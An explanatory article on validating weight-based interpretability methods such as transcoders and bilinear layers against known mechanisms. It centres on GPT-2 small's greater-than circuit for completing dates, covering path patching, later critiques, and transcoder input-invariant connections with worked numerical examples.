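# Testing weight-based interpretability on known mechanisms: transcoders and bilinear layers

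## Why test an interpretability method on a mechanism that is already known

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn their inputs into outputs. A network's weights are numbers set during training that stay the same afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes from the weights and an input, so they change from one input to the next. Most interpretability methods study activations. Weight-based methods try to describe the computation from the weights, without running the network on data.

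Either sort of description can look convincing and still be wrong, and for most networks nobody has a correct description to compare it with. One remedy is to test a method on a computation that researchers already understand. They have tested weight-based methods this way on a small language model that completes dates, an image classifier with one simple task, and networks that play the board game Othello.

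### How a transformer works

The model is GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a system that OpenAI released in 2019. It is a transformer, like almost all current language models, but with about 120 million weights it is tiny by present standards.

A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (just over 50,000 in GPT-2 small), and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small assigns higher probabilities to two-digit endings above 32. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) analyses how the model does this.

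The network first looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The embedding is the starting value of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The stream is one running vector per token position, and every later part of the network adds its output to it. At any depth, it therefore equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier parts.

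GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each adds to the residual stream twice. If x is the stream's vector at one position, attention gives x′ = x + (the sum of the heads' outputs), and the MLP then gives x″ = x′ + MLP(x′).

Only attention heads move information between positions. A head computes how strongly to draw on each position up to the current one, takes a linear function of the stream at those positions, and adds the result at the current position. In the date example, attention has to carry the information "32" forward to the final "17", where the network makes its prediction.

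The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are its neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as dimensions in the residual stream.

After the last layer, the network computes a logit for each vocabulary token by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's unembedding vector, which is fixed. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

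### Features, circuits and experiments on them

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that they take to represent one property of the input or output, such as "this is a Polish surname". A circuit is a small set of connected components that is thought to produce one behaviour. These components can be whole attention heads and MLPs or single features.

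Researchers find out which parts of a network a behaviour depends on by interfering with them. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and the loss in performance shows how much the behaviour depended on that component. Patching replaces the output with the same component's output on a different input. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe storing an activation while the network processes "the capital of Italy is" and inserting it while the network processes "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the component carries information about the country. The experiment cannot detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

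A common way to score a patch is to divide the change it causes by the total difference between the two runs. A score of zero means the patch did nothing, and a score of one means it reproduced the full difference. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of networks that predict a property of elliptic curves, uses this score.

Direct logit attribution doesn't require a second run of the model. The final vector is a sum of component outputs, so each logit is also a sum of component contributions if layer normalisation, a rescaling step, is held fixed. A component's contribution to a token's logit is the dot product of the component's output with the token's unembedding vector.

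Suppose the stream had two dimensions instead of 768, and an MLP added (3, 1) to it. Let the unembedding vector of "41" be (2, −1) and that of "20" be (−1, 2). The MLP's direct contribution to "41" is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, and its direct contribution to "20" is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, a difference of 6 in favour of "41".

Direct attribution leaves out the effects a head has through later components, so a head that only supplies input to a later MLP can have an attribution near zero and still be indispensable. Detecting its importance requires an ablation or a patch.

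### Reading activations and reading weights

Strictly, conclusions from ablation and patching hold only for the inputs that the researcher tried. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give an example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose that patching on one input shows that a Polish-surname feature before an MLP helps to activate another feature after it. The experiment does not show whether an English surname would have done the same, or whether the later feature stays off on some other inputs where the Polish-surname feature is active. Averaging over many inputs does not settle these questions, and it discards what happened on any single input.

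Labelling a feature by the examples that activate it most has a similar weakness. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which people interpreted the same direction very differently depending on which text dataset the examples came from.

Weights do not depend on a choice of examples. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) likens working from them to reading a program rather than watching it run. In a transformer, layers add their outputs to a shared stream, which later layers take as input. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can therefore multiply an early layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix to calculate how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one adds. This connection is the same on every input, including untested ones. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable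 Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest that weight-based analysis might eventually support proofs that a layer's output stays within certain bounds, which no number of examples could provide.

MLPs are the obstacle to interpreting a model from its weights, because their nonlinear function makes a weight's effect depend on the neuron's other inputs. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied toy transformers without MLPs, and called this a major weakness of their work. ReLU, the simplest common nonlinear function, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. For example, the Polish-surname feature might contribute +2 to a ReLU neuron. If everything else contributes −5, the total is −3, and the neuron outputs 0 with or without the feature. If everything else contributes +1, the total is 3, and removing the feature would cut the output by 2. GPT-2 uses a smoother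 function that raises the same difficulty, and a feature is usually spread over many neurons, each with its own threshold.

Researchers have tested two main ways around this on known mechanisms. One is to train a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active substitute for the MLP, in which the link between two features is a fixed number multiplied by the activation of the earlier feature. The other is to build the network with bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input and contain no other nonlinearity. A transcoder works on existing models, but it only approximates the MLP and needs training data. A bilinear layer needs no approximation, but most existing models do not have one, so researchers have to train a new network with bilinear layers or convert an existing network by training it further.

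A connection computed from the weights has the same strength for every input, but it matters on a given input only if the earlier feature is active there. This makes it easy to read too much into a strong connection. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe transcoder features from weights and warn that even unusually strong connections do not always hold across contexts. Their method therefore runs the network on each candidate token and drops those that don't activate the feature.

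In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) encountered a related problem they call interference, in which many sizeable weights between features do not correspond to any understandable interaction. They obtained a clear picture of how a model adds two numbers only after restricting the weights to features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts. Because that restriction depends on activations, the analysis was no longer purely weight-based.

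One also cannot simply read the raw weights one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single weights to zero, had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, and checked the rules on fresh text. In two networks whose training had forced most weights to zero, the rules passed for 15 and 9.6 per cent of the remaining weights, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary networks. Most weight-based methods therefore look first for units that are easier to interpret, such as features, and then compute the connections between them.

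### What a match can establish

Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have regularly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they suggest testing methods against known answers as one remedy. Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If a method misses a mechanism that is there, its descriptions of unfamiliar networks are in doubt. If it finds the mechanism, it has passed one check on one computation, often a simple one, and a different mechanism might have passed the same check.

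Researchers also tend to know what they hope to find. Dunefsky and colleagues worried that if they knew the expected pattern in their own work, they may overlook the spurious connections that a faulty method produces alongside it. So they ran some of their analyses blind, forming a hypothesis about a feature before looking at any text that activates it. Most of the tests on known mechanisms lack this protection.

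*S^3martCirc* (2026) presents a method that recovers more of a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small than its competitors do, and infers that its results are more credible where the correct circuit is unknown. They may be, but the inference assumes that the unknown circuits resemble the known one, which a recovery score does not measure. *MechRL* (2026) treats recovery of published circuits as one of three conditions. The other two are that ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour and that a random circuit of the same size fails to reproduce it.

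The choice of score also matters. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took published circuits, including the greater-than circuit, and made alternatives of the same size by swapping some of their parts for others. They scored each circuit in the usual way, by replacing every signal from outside it and measuring how close the output stayed to that of the intact network. They then compared the ranking with how well each circuit performed on fresh prompts. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the score ranked the worse of two greater-than alternatives higher in 4.4 per cent of pairs. When the replacements were zeros, it did so in 53.4 per cent, and the circuit it ranked higher was on average about 25 percentage points less accurate. Part of this contrast is built in, because the check on fresh prompts also used signals from other prompts, but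 zero replacement still did no better than chance at picking the better circuit.

### Three kinds of reference answer

The strictest reference would be a network whose mechanism someone built in deliberately. A tool called Tracr does this by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer. But as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out, those weights are readable because a compiler produced them without any training. Success on a compiled network is therefore weak evidence about networks that learned their weights from data. For those, researchers have had to use less complete references.

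A circuit found earlier in the same network describes the network's internals, so researchers can compare it with a new reading part by part. The tests of transcoders and of cross-layer transcoders (whose features can add to the outputs of several layers) both use the greater-than circuit of Hanna and colleagues for this comparison. But the earlier circuit is itself inferred from ablations and patches and may have gaps or errors, so a mismatch can come from the circuit rather than the new reading. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that on another well-studied task, in which GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, different combinations of method and metric each detect a different incomplete part of the published circuit.

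The test of a bilinear classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, uses a hidden labelling rule as its reference. Such a rule is certain in a way that a circuit is not, because whoever made the data wrote it. But it specifies only what the network should output, not how the network computes it. The network may also have learned something slightly different: if it agrees with the rule on 96 images in 100, its outputs differ from the rule's on the other four.

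The rules of a game are just as certain, and they cover more than the final output. In Othello, they determine the legal moves and the state of the board after every move, so a researcher can look for the board state inside the network and check it square by square. The rules do not determine how a network computes either one, and a network could predict legal moves with a large collection of shortcuts that no player would recognise as the rules. The tests on Othello networks compare what researchers find in the weights with these rules.

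## The reference answer: how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1732 to 17"

Hanna and colleagues worked out the greater-than circuit by hand, from experiments on a single sentence template, "The NOUN lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". NOUN is one of 120 nouns for things with a duration, such as "pilgrimage" or "marriage". XX is a century from 11 to 17, and YY is a start year from 02 to 98. Any two-digit number above YY is a correct completion.

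The choice of years depends on how GPT-2 splits text into tokens. Frequent strings have their own token and rarer ones are split, so "1700" stays whole while "1732" becomes "17" and "32". In ordinary text, the token "17" is never followed by "00", so it would be odd to expect "00" as an answer. Hanna and colleagues therefore left out every year that has its own token, mainly round centuries and years in the 20th century. They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining start year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer.

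### Scoring the behaviour

If p_y is the probability that the model gives to the two-digit ending y, the main score is

probability difference = (sum of p_y over all y > YY) − (sum of p_y over all y ≤ YY).

If the start year ends in 32 and the model puts 0.80 of its probability on endings from 33 to 99, 0.10 on endings up to 32, and 0.10 on tokens that are not years, the score is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

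A model that always predicted "99" would score close to 1 while ignoring the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured cutoff sharpness, the probability of the year just after YY minus that of the year just before it.

On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average probability difference of 81.7 per cent and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0 per cent. Its most likely answer was always correct. The probabilities jump just after the start year and fall 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because the model has learned how long wars and dynasties usually last.

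### Path patching

Ordinary patching replaces a component's output everywhere, so it also changes the input to all later components. If patching MLP 10 damages the answer, it may do so directly or through MLP 11, which takes MLP 10's output as part of its input and is the last MLP in GPT-2 small (layers are numbered from 0). Path patching separates these two effects by replacing the output along only one chosen route.

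The replacement signals come from a copy of each prompt in which the start year ends in 01. To test MLP 10's direct route on the 1732 prompt, one runs the model on the 1701 version, stores MLP 10's output, and substitutes it for the original output in the final sum that produces the logits. MLP 11 still receives the original output. If MLP 10 normally raises the years above 32, it now raises the years above 01, many of which are wrong, and the probability difference falls.

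This contrast picks out components that carry or use the start year. It misses components whose output is the same for 1732 and 1701, such as one that only signals that a two-digit year should come next. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses among years, but not why it predicts a year at all.

Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first patched the direct route from each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs to the logits, one at a time. MLPs 8 to 11 mattered most, along with head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9). To find which components carry the start year to these MLPs, they then patched routes that pass through each of the four, starting with the last. MLPs 9 to 11 relied heavily on the MLPs before them. MLP 9 also relied on head 9.1, and MLP 8 on six earlier heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

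That gives a circuit of seven heads and four MLPs. To test it, Hanna and colleagues fed the 01 version to the whole model except along the circuit's routes. The probability difference was 72.7 per cent, about 89 per cent of the intact model's, even though the 01 version pushed most of the network towards wrong answers. When they instead gave the circuit the 01 version and everything else the normal prompt, the difference fell to −36.6 per cent.

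An appendix traces the circuit back to the input. At the position of the start year, MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0 prepare the information that the later heads use. With these routes specified as well, the score was 71.5 per cent. In that test, the heads' queries, which help determine where they attend, still came from the normal prompt.

### What the heads and MLPs do

At the last position, the circuit's heads attend to the start year. Direct logit attribution shows that their output raises the score of YY itself more than that of any other token. If the model did nothing more, it would complete the end year as 1732. Hanna and colleagues interpret this output as a signal to later components of which year to exceed.

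The late MLPs compare possible end years with the start year, YY. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 make years after YY more likely. MLP 11 does much the same but mainly raises roughly the first 50 years after YY, which limits the event's length. MLP 8's direct output marks the start year without separating later years from earlier ones, and most of its effect passes through the other MLPs. Patching its direct route cut performance by 14 per cent, while patching its indirect routes cut it by 39 per cent. For MLP 10, the direct route accounted for a 56 per cent drop and the indirect routes for 16 per cent. MLP 9 contributed about equally through both.

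To find out how an MLP compares two numbers, Hanna and colleagues looked most closely at MLP 10, patching the direct contribution of each of its 3,072 neurons. Most made almost no difference. Each of the few that mattered raises the logits of some years and lowers those of others, but none could perform the comparison alone, because the correct set of endings changes with every start year. A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so the start year can change the scale but not the neuron's relative effect on each ending.

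Several neurons together can produce a greater-than pattern. For example, suppose a model has only three possible endings, 20, 50 and 80. Neuron A changes their scores in the proportions (−1, +1, +1) and neuron B in the proportions (−1, −1, +1). If the start year ends in 35, an activation of 2 in A and 0 in B gives (−2, +2, +2), which favours 50 and 80. If it ends in 65, an activation of 0 in A and 2 in B gives (−2, −2, +2), which favours only 80. In MLP 10, the summed output of the ten most important neurons forms a rough greater-than pattern, and the top 100 or 200 give a sharper one.

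Hanna and colleagues repeated the neuron analysis by patching the neurons' direct routes to the output, which accounts for the final normalisation step. They found the same patterns at a different scale.

### What the study left open

The neuron analysis explains what MLP 10 writes much better than what it reads. It does not show how the weights turn "32" into the right mixture of activations, which the later transcoder analyses are meant to explain.

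Hanna and colleagues found a candidate for how the MLPs' inputs represent the start year. When they projected those inputs onto two dimensions, the points lay in order of start year, like the numbers on a dial. But removing those dimensions hardly affected the model's performance. Even erasing all the information about the start year that a linear function could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7 to 64.7 per cent. These results count against a simple account in which the heads deliver the year along a few readable directions. The MLPs may use a nonlinear representation of the year, or get it by another route.

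The results on other prompts were mixed. Restricted to the original circuit, the model kept 98.8 per cent of its performance on "The NOUN started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", and 88.9 per cent on a prompt about a range of prices. On a rising list of years it kept 67.8 per cent, which rose to 90.3 per cent after Hanna and colleagues added MLP 7 and two more heads to the circuit. On "17YY is smaller than 17", where the same comparison would have helped, GPT-2 small used different components and repeated YY.

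GPT-2 small also uses this circuit when it should not. Given "The NOUN ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", it should predict a number smaller than YY but predicts a larger one. Hanna and colleagues could not tell whether the MLPs encode a general notion of size or a lookup table of which years follow which, and suspected something in between.

The circuit has good causal support, but it is still a hypothesis about a trained network. The evidence that its components matter comes from one family of prompts and one kind of replacement, and the account of their roles is partly an interpretation of patterns in their outputs.

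### Later re-examinations

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search. Its algorithm works through the connections between components from output to input and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. It kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. This supports the circuit's main parts, but the algorithm used the same kind of 01 prompts, so both searches would miss anything those prompts don't reveal.

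The evidence for the individual connections is weaker. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether the circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing it eliminates the ability entirely, and whether every connection in it is needed. The greater-than circuit failed all three tests, while two circuits that had been compiled into small transformers passed them. The researchers could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections with no loss of faithfulness, so a new method that leaves out some published connections has not necessarily missed anything. The circuit still reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the network.

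Shi and colleagues also cast doubt on the reverse test. On this task, replacing the signals in the whole model did less damage than replacing those in the circuit alone, but this effect disappeared when they used zeros as replacements. A large drop such as the one to −36.6 per cent therefore depends partly on mixing signals from two prompts, which makes it weaker evidence than it seems that the circuit is necessary.

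Some of the shortfall in the forward test comes from the MLPs that Hanna and colleagues left out. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) keeps every MLP and the published heads, and reports a score of 0.768, compared with 0.727 for the original circuit. The comparison is loose because it used only 100 prompts and a different form of ablation. The paper also lists eight heads as the published set, adding head 6.1, which is not in the main circuit.

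Averages can hide prompts on which a circuit fails badly. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such prompts by running three published circuits on a million pairs of normal and replacement prompts. It measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which is zero when the two are identical. The greater-than circuit was the most robust, with an average of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31; the other two had maximums of 12.07 and 14.64. Even in its ten worst cases, the greater-than circuit's most likely answer matched the model's. Those cases combined a very late start year, such as 94, with a replacement year of 01, where the two sets of valid answers differ most. The average of 2.09 is still well above zero, so the circuit predicts the model's most likely year better than its full probability distribution.

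Other work makes the division of labour between heads and MLPs less clear. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found that head 9.1 behaves like a "successor head", which takes an item such as a number or a month and promotes the next one. The head attends almost entirely to the latest number in a list, though MLP 9 seems to be mostly responsible for finding the next number. *Successor Heads* (2023), which introduced the idea, also reports a bias towards larger numbers that is visible in the weights. If head 9.1 has this bias, it starts the greater-than comparison as well as passing on the start year, which would fit its unusually strong direct effect on the logits.

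*Beyond Components* (2025) split the weights of heads 5.5, 6.9 and 9.1 into separate directions and found that, in head 9.1, several directions together locate the year. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly split the MLPs' output matrices, ranked the resulting 9,208 units by their contribution to the greater-than task, and illustrated six from layers 6, 8 and 10. Four seem to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. That fits the original account, but six units is a small sample, and the labels come from about 2,000 tokens of text.

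A method that needs no 01 prompts gives a partly different list of heads. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares how the model's loss responds to small weight changes across paraphrases of the same prompt. It attributes numerical comparison mainly to heads 9.1 and 10.7, though 10.7 is not in the original circuit. The paper gives this label only to heads that matter for this kind of task and matter little for others. Keeping just the directions associated with the two heads improved the logit difference by 0.32, while nine components shared by all twelve of the paper's tasks improved it by 0.99. The result supports head 9.1 and suggests adding 10.7, but it doesn't rule out the other six heads in the original circuit.

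The original circuit treats a component as the same at every position in the sentence. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) finds circuits that distinguish positions and are as faithful on this task as ordinary circuits, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

The most serious challenge is to the idea that the task has one circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) identified a circuit for each prompt separately and found that differently worded templates activate different circuits, including for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. This finding is compatible with the 98.8 per cent that Hanna and colleagues retained on a reworded prompt. Wu and colleagues compare the most important connections throughout the network, while the test by Hanna and colleagues replaced nothing that feeds into the seven heads. Two prompts could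 therefore rely on different connections into those heads, or within the circuit, and the score would not fall.

Results on other tasks support the same conclusion. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two circuits in GPT-2 that both perfectly identify who receives something in a sentence, yet share only 4.1 per cent of their connections. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks and obtained a single circuit that scored well on both. A high score therefore does not show that a circuit contains only one mechanism. Neither paper reports a test on greater-than.

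## Transcoders applied to the greater-than circuit

Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to explain the input of MLP 10 as well as its output. They wanted to trace a start year such as 37 from its token, through attention and MLP 10, to the scores for the possible end years.

### The substitute for the MLP

A transcoder imitates an MLP with a wider, sparsely active layer. If x is the vector that enters the MLP, the transcoder computes

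z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec.

Each number in z is the activation of one feature. Row i of W_enc is the encoder vector of feature i. The transcoder computes the activation by taking the dot product of this vector with x, adding a bias, and applying ReLU. Column i of W_dec is the feature's decoder vector, which the transcoder multiplies by the activation and adds to its output. In GPT-2 small, x has 768 entries and the MLP has 3,072 neurons. The transcoder has 24,576 features, 32 times the number of entries in x.

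Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁.

The first term of the transcoder's training loss is the squared distance between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. The second is the sum of all feature activations, multiplied by a constant λ chosen by the researchers. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the imitation worse. Without the second term, the transcoder could use thousands of features on every token and would be no easier to understand than the neurons.

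Sparse autoencoders, a more common tool, have the same two matrices but learn to reproduce their own input. They can show which features are present at one point in the network. A transcoder replaces an MLP's neurons, whereas a pair of autoencoders on either side of the MLP leaves the neurons in place between the two sets of features. With autoencoders, the effect of an earlier feature on a later one therefore depends on how those neurons respond to the particular input.

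Dunefsky and colleagues first checked whether transcoders are worse than autoencoders in other respects, and found that they are not. They looked at the texts that most activate 50 random features of each kind in Pythia-410M, another small language model, without knowing which kind each feature was. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable. Transcoders also did at least as well at combining sparsity with accurate next-token prediction in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. The researchers had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have disadvantaged the autoencoders.

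For GPT-2 small, this comparison used layer 8, not layer 10. Prediction loss is also a lenient measure in layer 8, because replacing the whole MLP with its average output raised the loss by less than about 0.1. A transcoder could therefore miss much of what the MLP does with little effect on the average loss. Only the greater-than experiments give evidence of how well the layer 10 transcoder imitates the MLP on dates.

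### Splitting a contribution into two factors

Let e be the encoder vector of a transcoder feature in a later layer, and let b be the feature's bias. On a token where the transcoder's input is x, the feature's activation is ReLU(e · x + b). If the feature is active, this equals e · x + b. Since b is the same for every input, one can explain the activation by explaining e · x.

Because the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, e · x is a sum too, with one term for each earlier component. The contribution of an earlier MLP is e · MLP(x₀), where x₀ is that MLP's input. If its transcoder is a good imitation, then

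e · MLP(x₀) ≈ e · TC(x₀) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x₀)(dᵢ · e) + a constant,

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i in the earlier transcoder. The contribution of that one feature is therefore

zᵢ(x₀) × (dᵢ · e).

The activation zᵢ changes from input to input, while the dot product dᵢ · e depends only on the weights of the two transcoders. This dot product, the input-invariant connection, is the amount that one unit of activation in the earlier feature adds to the later feature's sum.

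With autoencoders, one would have to estimate the same contribution from a gradient, which measures how much the later feature changes when the earlier one changes slightly. The gradient passes through the MLP's neurons, so it also varies with the input, and neither factor would describe the network across all inputs.

The transcoder confines the nonlinearity to single features, each with one threshold, so the path from the output of one feature to the input of the next is linear. The derivation still assumes that the later feature is active. If it is not, the earlier feature's contribution may have no effect.

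Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each MLP and each set of attention heads, is also nonlinear. Dunefsky and colleagues treated it as multiplication by a constant, which they estimated from the activations. The constant differs between inputs, but it scales all direct contributions to a feature at one position equally, so it does not change their ranking.

### Connections through an attention head

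In a date prompt, a feature that responds to the start year can influence MLP 10 at the final position only through an attention head.

A head's output at position t is the sum, over all positions s up to t, of a × W_OV x_s. Here x_s is the stream at position s, and a is the attention score, which measures how strongly the head draws on s. The output-value matrix W_OV is a fixed linear map that determines what the head passes on. Position s thus contributes

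a × (e · W_OV x_s) = a × ((W_OVᵀ e) · x_s)

to a later feature with encoder vector e. The vector W_OVᵀ e acts as a new encoder vector, moved back through the head to position s. If feature i is active at that position, with decoder vector dᵢ, its contribution through the head is

zᵢ × a × (dᵢ · W_OVᵀ e).

Only the last factor comes from the weights alone. The attention score depends on the tokens at both positions, and Dunefsky and colleagues took it from a run of the model.

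### De-embeddings

Token embeddings are also part of the stream, so the same calculation works for them. If the columns of W_E are the vocabulary's token embeddings, W_Eᵀ e lists how strongly each token directly drives the feature with encoder vector e. This list is the feature's de-embedding. For one feature in MLP 0, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to certain European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

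De-embeddings work best in MLP 0, because only the embeddings and the attention heads of layer 0 come before it. Most of the input to a feature in MLP 10 comes from other components, which its own de-embedding would leave out. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore calculated which MLP 0 features connect most strongly to an MLP 10 feature through head 9.1, and then took the de-embeddings of those features.

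Here is an example of all the steps together, using a two-dimensional stream and leaving out layer normalisation and the attention heads of layer 0. Feature A in MLP 0 has encoder vector (1, 2), bias −2 and decoder vector (2, 1). The token "32" has embedding (2, 1), and "cat" has embedding (1, −1).

A's de-embedding score is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 for "32" and 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1 for "cat". After the bias and ReLU, A's activation is 2 on "32" and 0 on "cat".

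Suppose feature A has decoder vector (2, 1), and feature B in MLP 10 has encoder vector e = (1, 3). The W_OV matrix of a head between them swaps the two coordinates, so W_OVᵀ e = (3, 1). The input-invariant connection from A to B through this head is (2, 1) · (3, 1) = 7. If A has activation 2 at "32" and the head's attention score for that token is 0.25, A contributes 2 × 0.25 × 7 = 3.5 to B.

Following the vectors forward confirms this. A adds 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2) to the stream at the position of "32". The head swaps the coordinates and multiplies them by 0.25, which gives (0.5, 1). The dot product of this vector with (1, 3) is 3.5. If the token had been "cat", the connection would still be 7, but A would contribute nothing.

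### From one prompt to 100

The reanalysis of the greater-than circuit used both calculations from weights and runs on prompts. In the table, "weights" includes the weights of the transcoders, which were trained on the model's activations.

| Step | Evidence used |
|---|---|
| Train the transcoders | MLP inputs and outputs on web text |
| Trace the main contributions on one date prompt | Weights and activations on that prompt |
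| Rank MLP 10 features by how much their activation varies | Activations on 100 date prompts |
| Find which MLP 0 features feed them on those prompts | Weights and activations on the same prompts |
| Find which MLP 0 features connect to them most strongly through head 9.1 | Weights only |
| List the tokens that drive those MLP 0 features | Weights only |
| Calculate how each MLP 10 feature directly affects the year logits | Weights, apart from the scale set by the final normalisation |
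| Remove features or neurons and score the model | Runs on the 100 prompts |

On the single prompt, Dunefsky and colleagues searched backwards from a chosen starting point. The search calculates how much every earlier feature and head contributes to that point, keeps the few largest contributors, and repeats the calculation for each of them. It then merges the resulting paths into one graph. Keeping only the largest contributors makes the graph readable, but the search can miss a group of features whose small contributions add up to a large one.

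Features in MLP 10 were prominent in the search results, and they received input from earlier features through head 9.1. Dunefsky and colleagues took this to confirm the original analysis, since both components are in the published circuit. The components match that circuit better than the connection between them does. Hanna and colleagues had found that head 9.1 acts directly on the logits and feeds into MLP 9, while MLP 10 relies heavily on the MLPs before it. The transcoder path instead runs directly from head 9.1 to MLP 10. Both accounts may be right, because path patching measures the loss in performance while the search adds up direct contributions, but the search does not reproduce the path-patching result. It also provides no comparison for the six other heads or for MLPs 8, 9 and 11.

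Dunefsky and colleagues next ran the model on all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", with YY from 00 to 99, and ranked the MLP 10 features by the variance of their activations. Variance is a reasonable first filter because a feature with the same activation on every prompt cannot help the model distinguish one start year from another.

Variance is a rough measure, however. Doubling a feature's activation and halving its decoder vector would leave the transcoder's output unchanged but quadruple the variance. Variance also does not measure whether a feature pushes the model towards the right years.

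For the features with the highest variance, the largest contributions through head 9.1 came from MLP 0 features whose top tokens were two-digit numbers. This result was expected, because the start year in nearly every prompt is a two-digit token and the original analysis had already shown that the head attends to it.

### The connections computed from weights

In the more informative step, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated the input-invariant connections from the MLP 0 features, through head 9.1, to the same MLP 10 features. This calculation used no prompts, so every MLP 0 feature was a candidate. Two-digit numbers again appeared among the top tokens of the most strongly connected features. The researchers found this somewhat unexpected, because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

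Two-digit numbers make up about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary. If the tokens were random, a list of ten would include at least one two-digit number about 2 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten such lists would include one about 18 per cent of the time. A single number somewhere in the lists could therefore easily be chance, but several numbers in most of the lists would be very unlikely to be. Dunefsky and colleagues report that the lists contained two-digit numbers, but not how many.

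Random tokens are also too easy a comparison. A transcoder feature tends to respond to similar tokens, so a list that contains one number is likely to contain others. Earlier work found that head 9.1 promotes the next item in numerical sequences, so it may also favour numbers whatever feature it feeds. In that case, number features could have strong connections even to MLP 10 features that have nothing to do with dates.

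The paper does not repeat the calculation for randomly chosen MLP 10 features or for other heads, so it is unclear how specific the connection is. The result does establish that the weights contain a route from number tokens to the features that vary most on date prompts. Other evidence is needed to show that the model uses this route to compare years.

Dunefsky and colleagues calculated the direct logit attribution to each year token for the three MLP 10 features with the highest variance (numbers 1954, 21238 and 10437). They compared the results with a score for how strongly each start year activates the feature.

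The score for each start year is a weighted sum of the de-embedding scores of the ten MLP 0 features most strongly connected to the MLP 10 feature through head 9.1, with each feature weighted by the strength of its connection. The highest-scoring start years were those for which the MLP 10 feature raises later years and lowers earlier ones. For instance, such a feature might respond to start years in the 40s, raise endings from 50 upwards and lower endings below 40.

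On this basis, Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that a small set of features approximates MLP 10's computation, with each feature responding to a range of start years and raising the model's scores for the years that follow. This link between input and output within a single feature is the transcoder's most useful addition, because the neuron analysis could not provide it.

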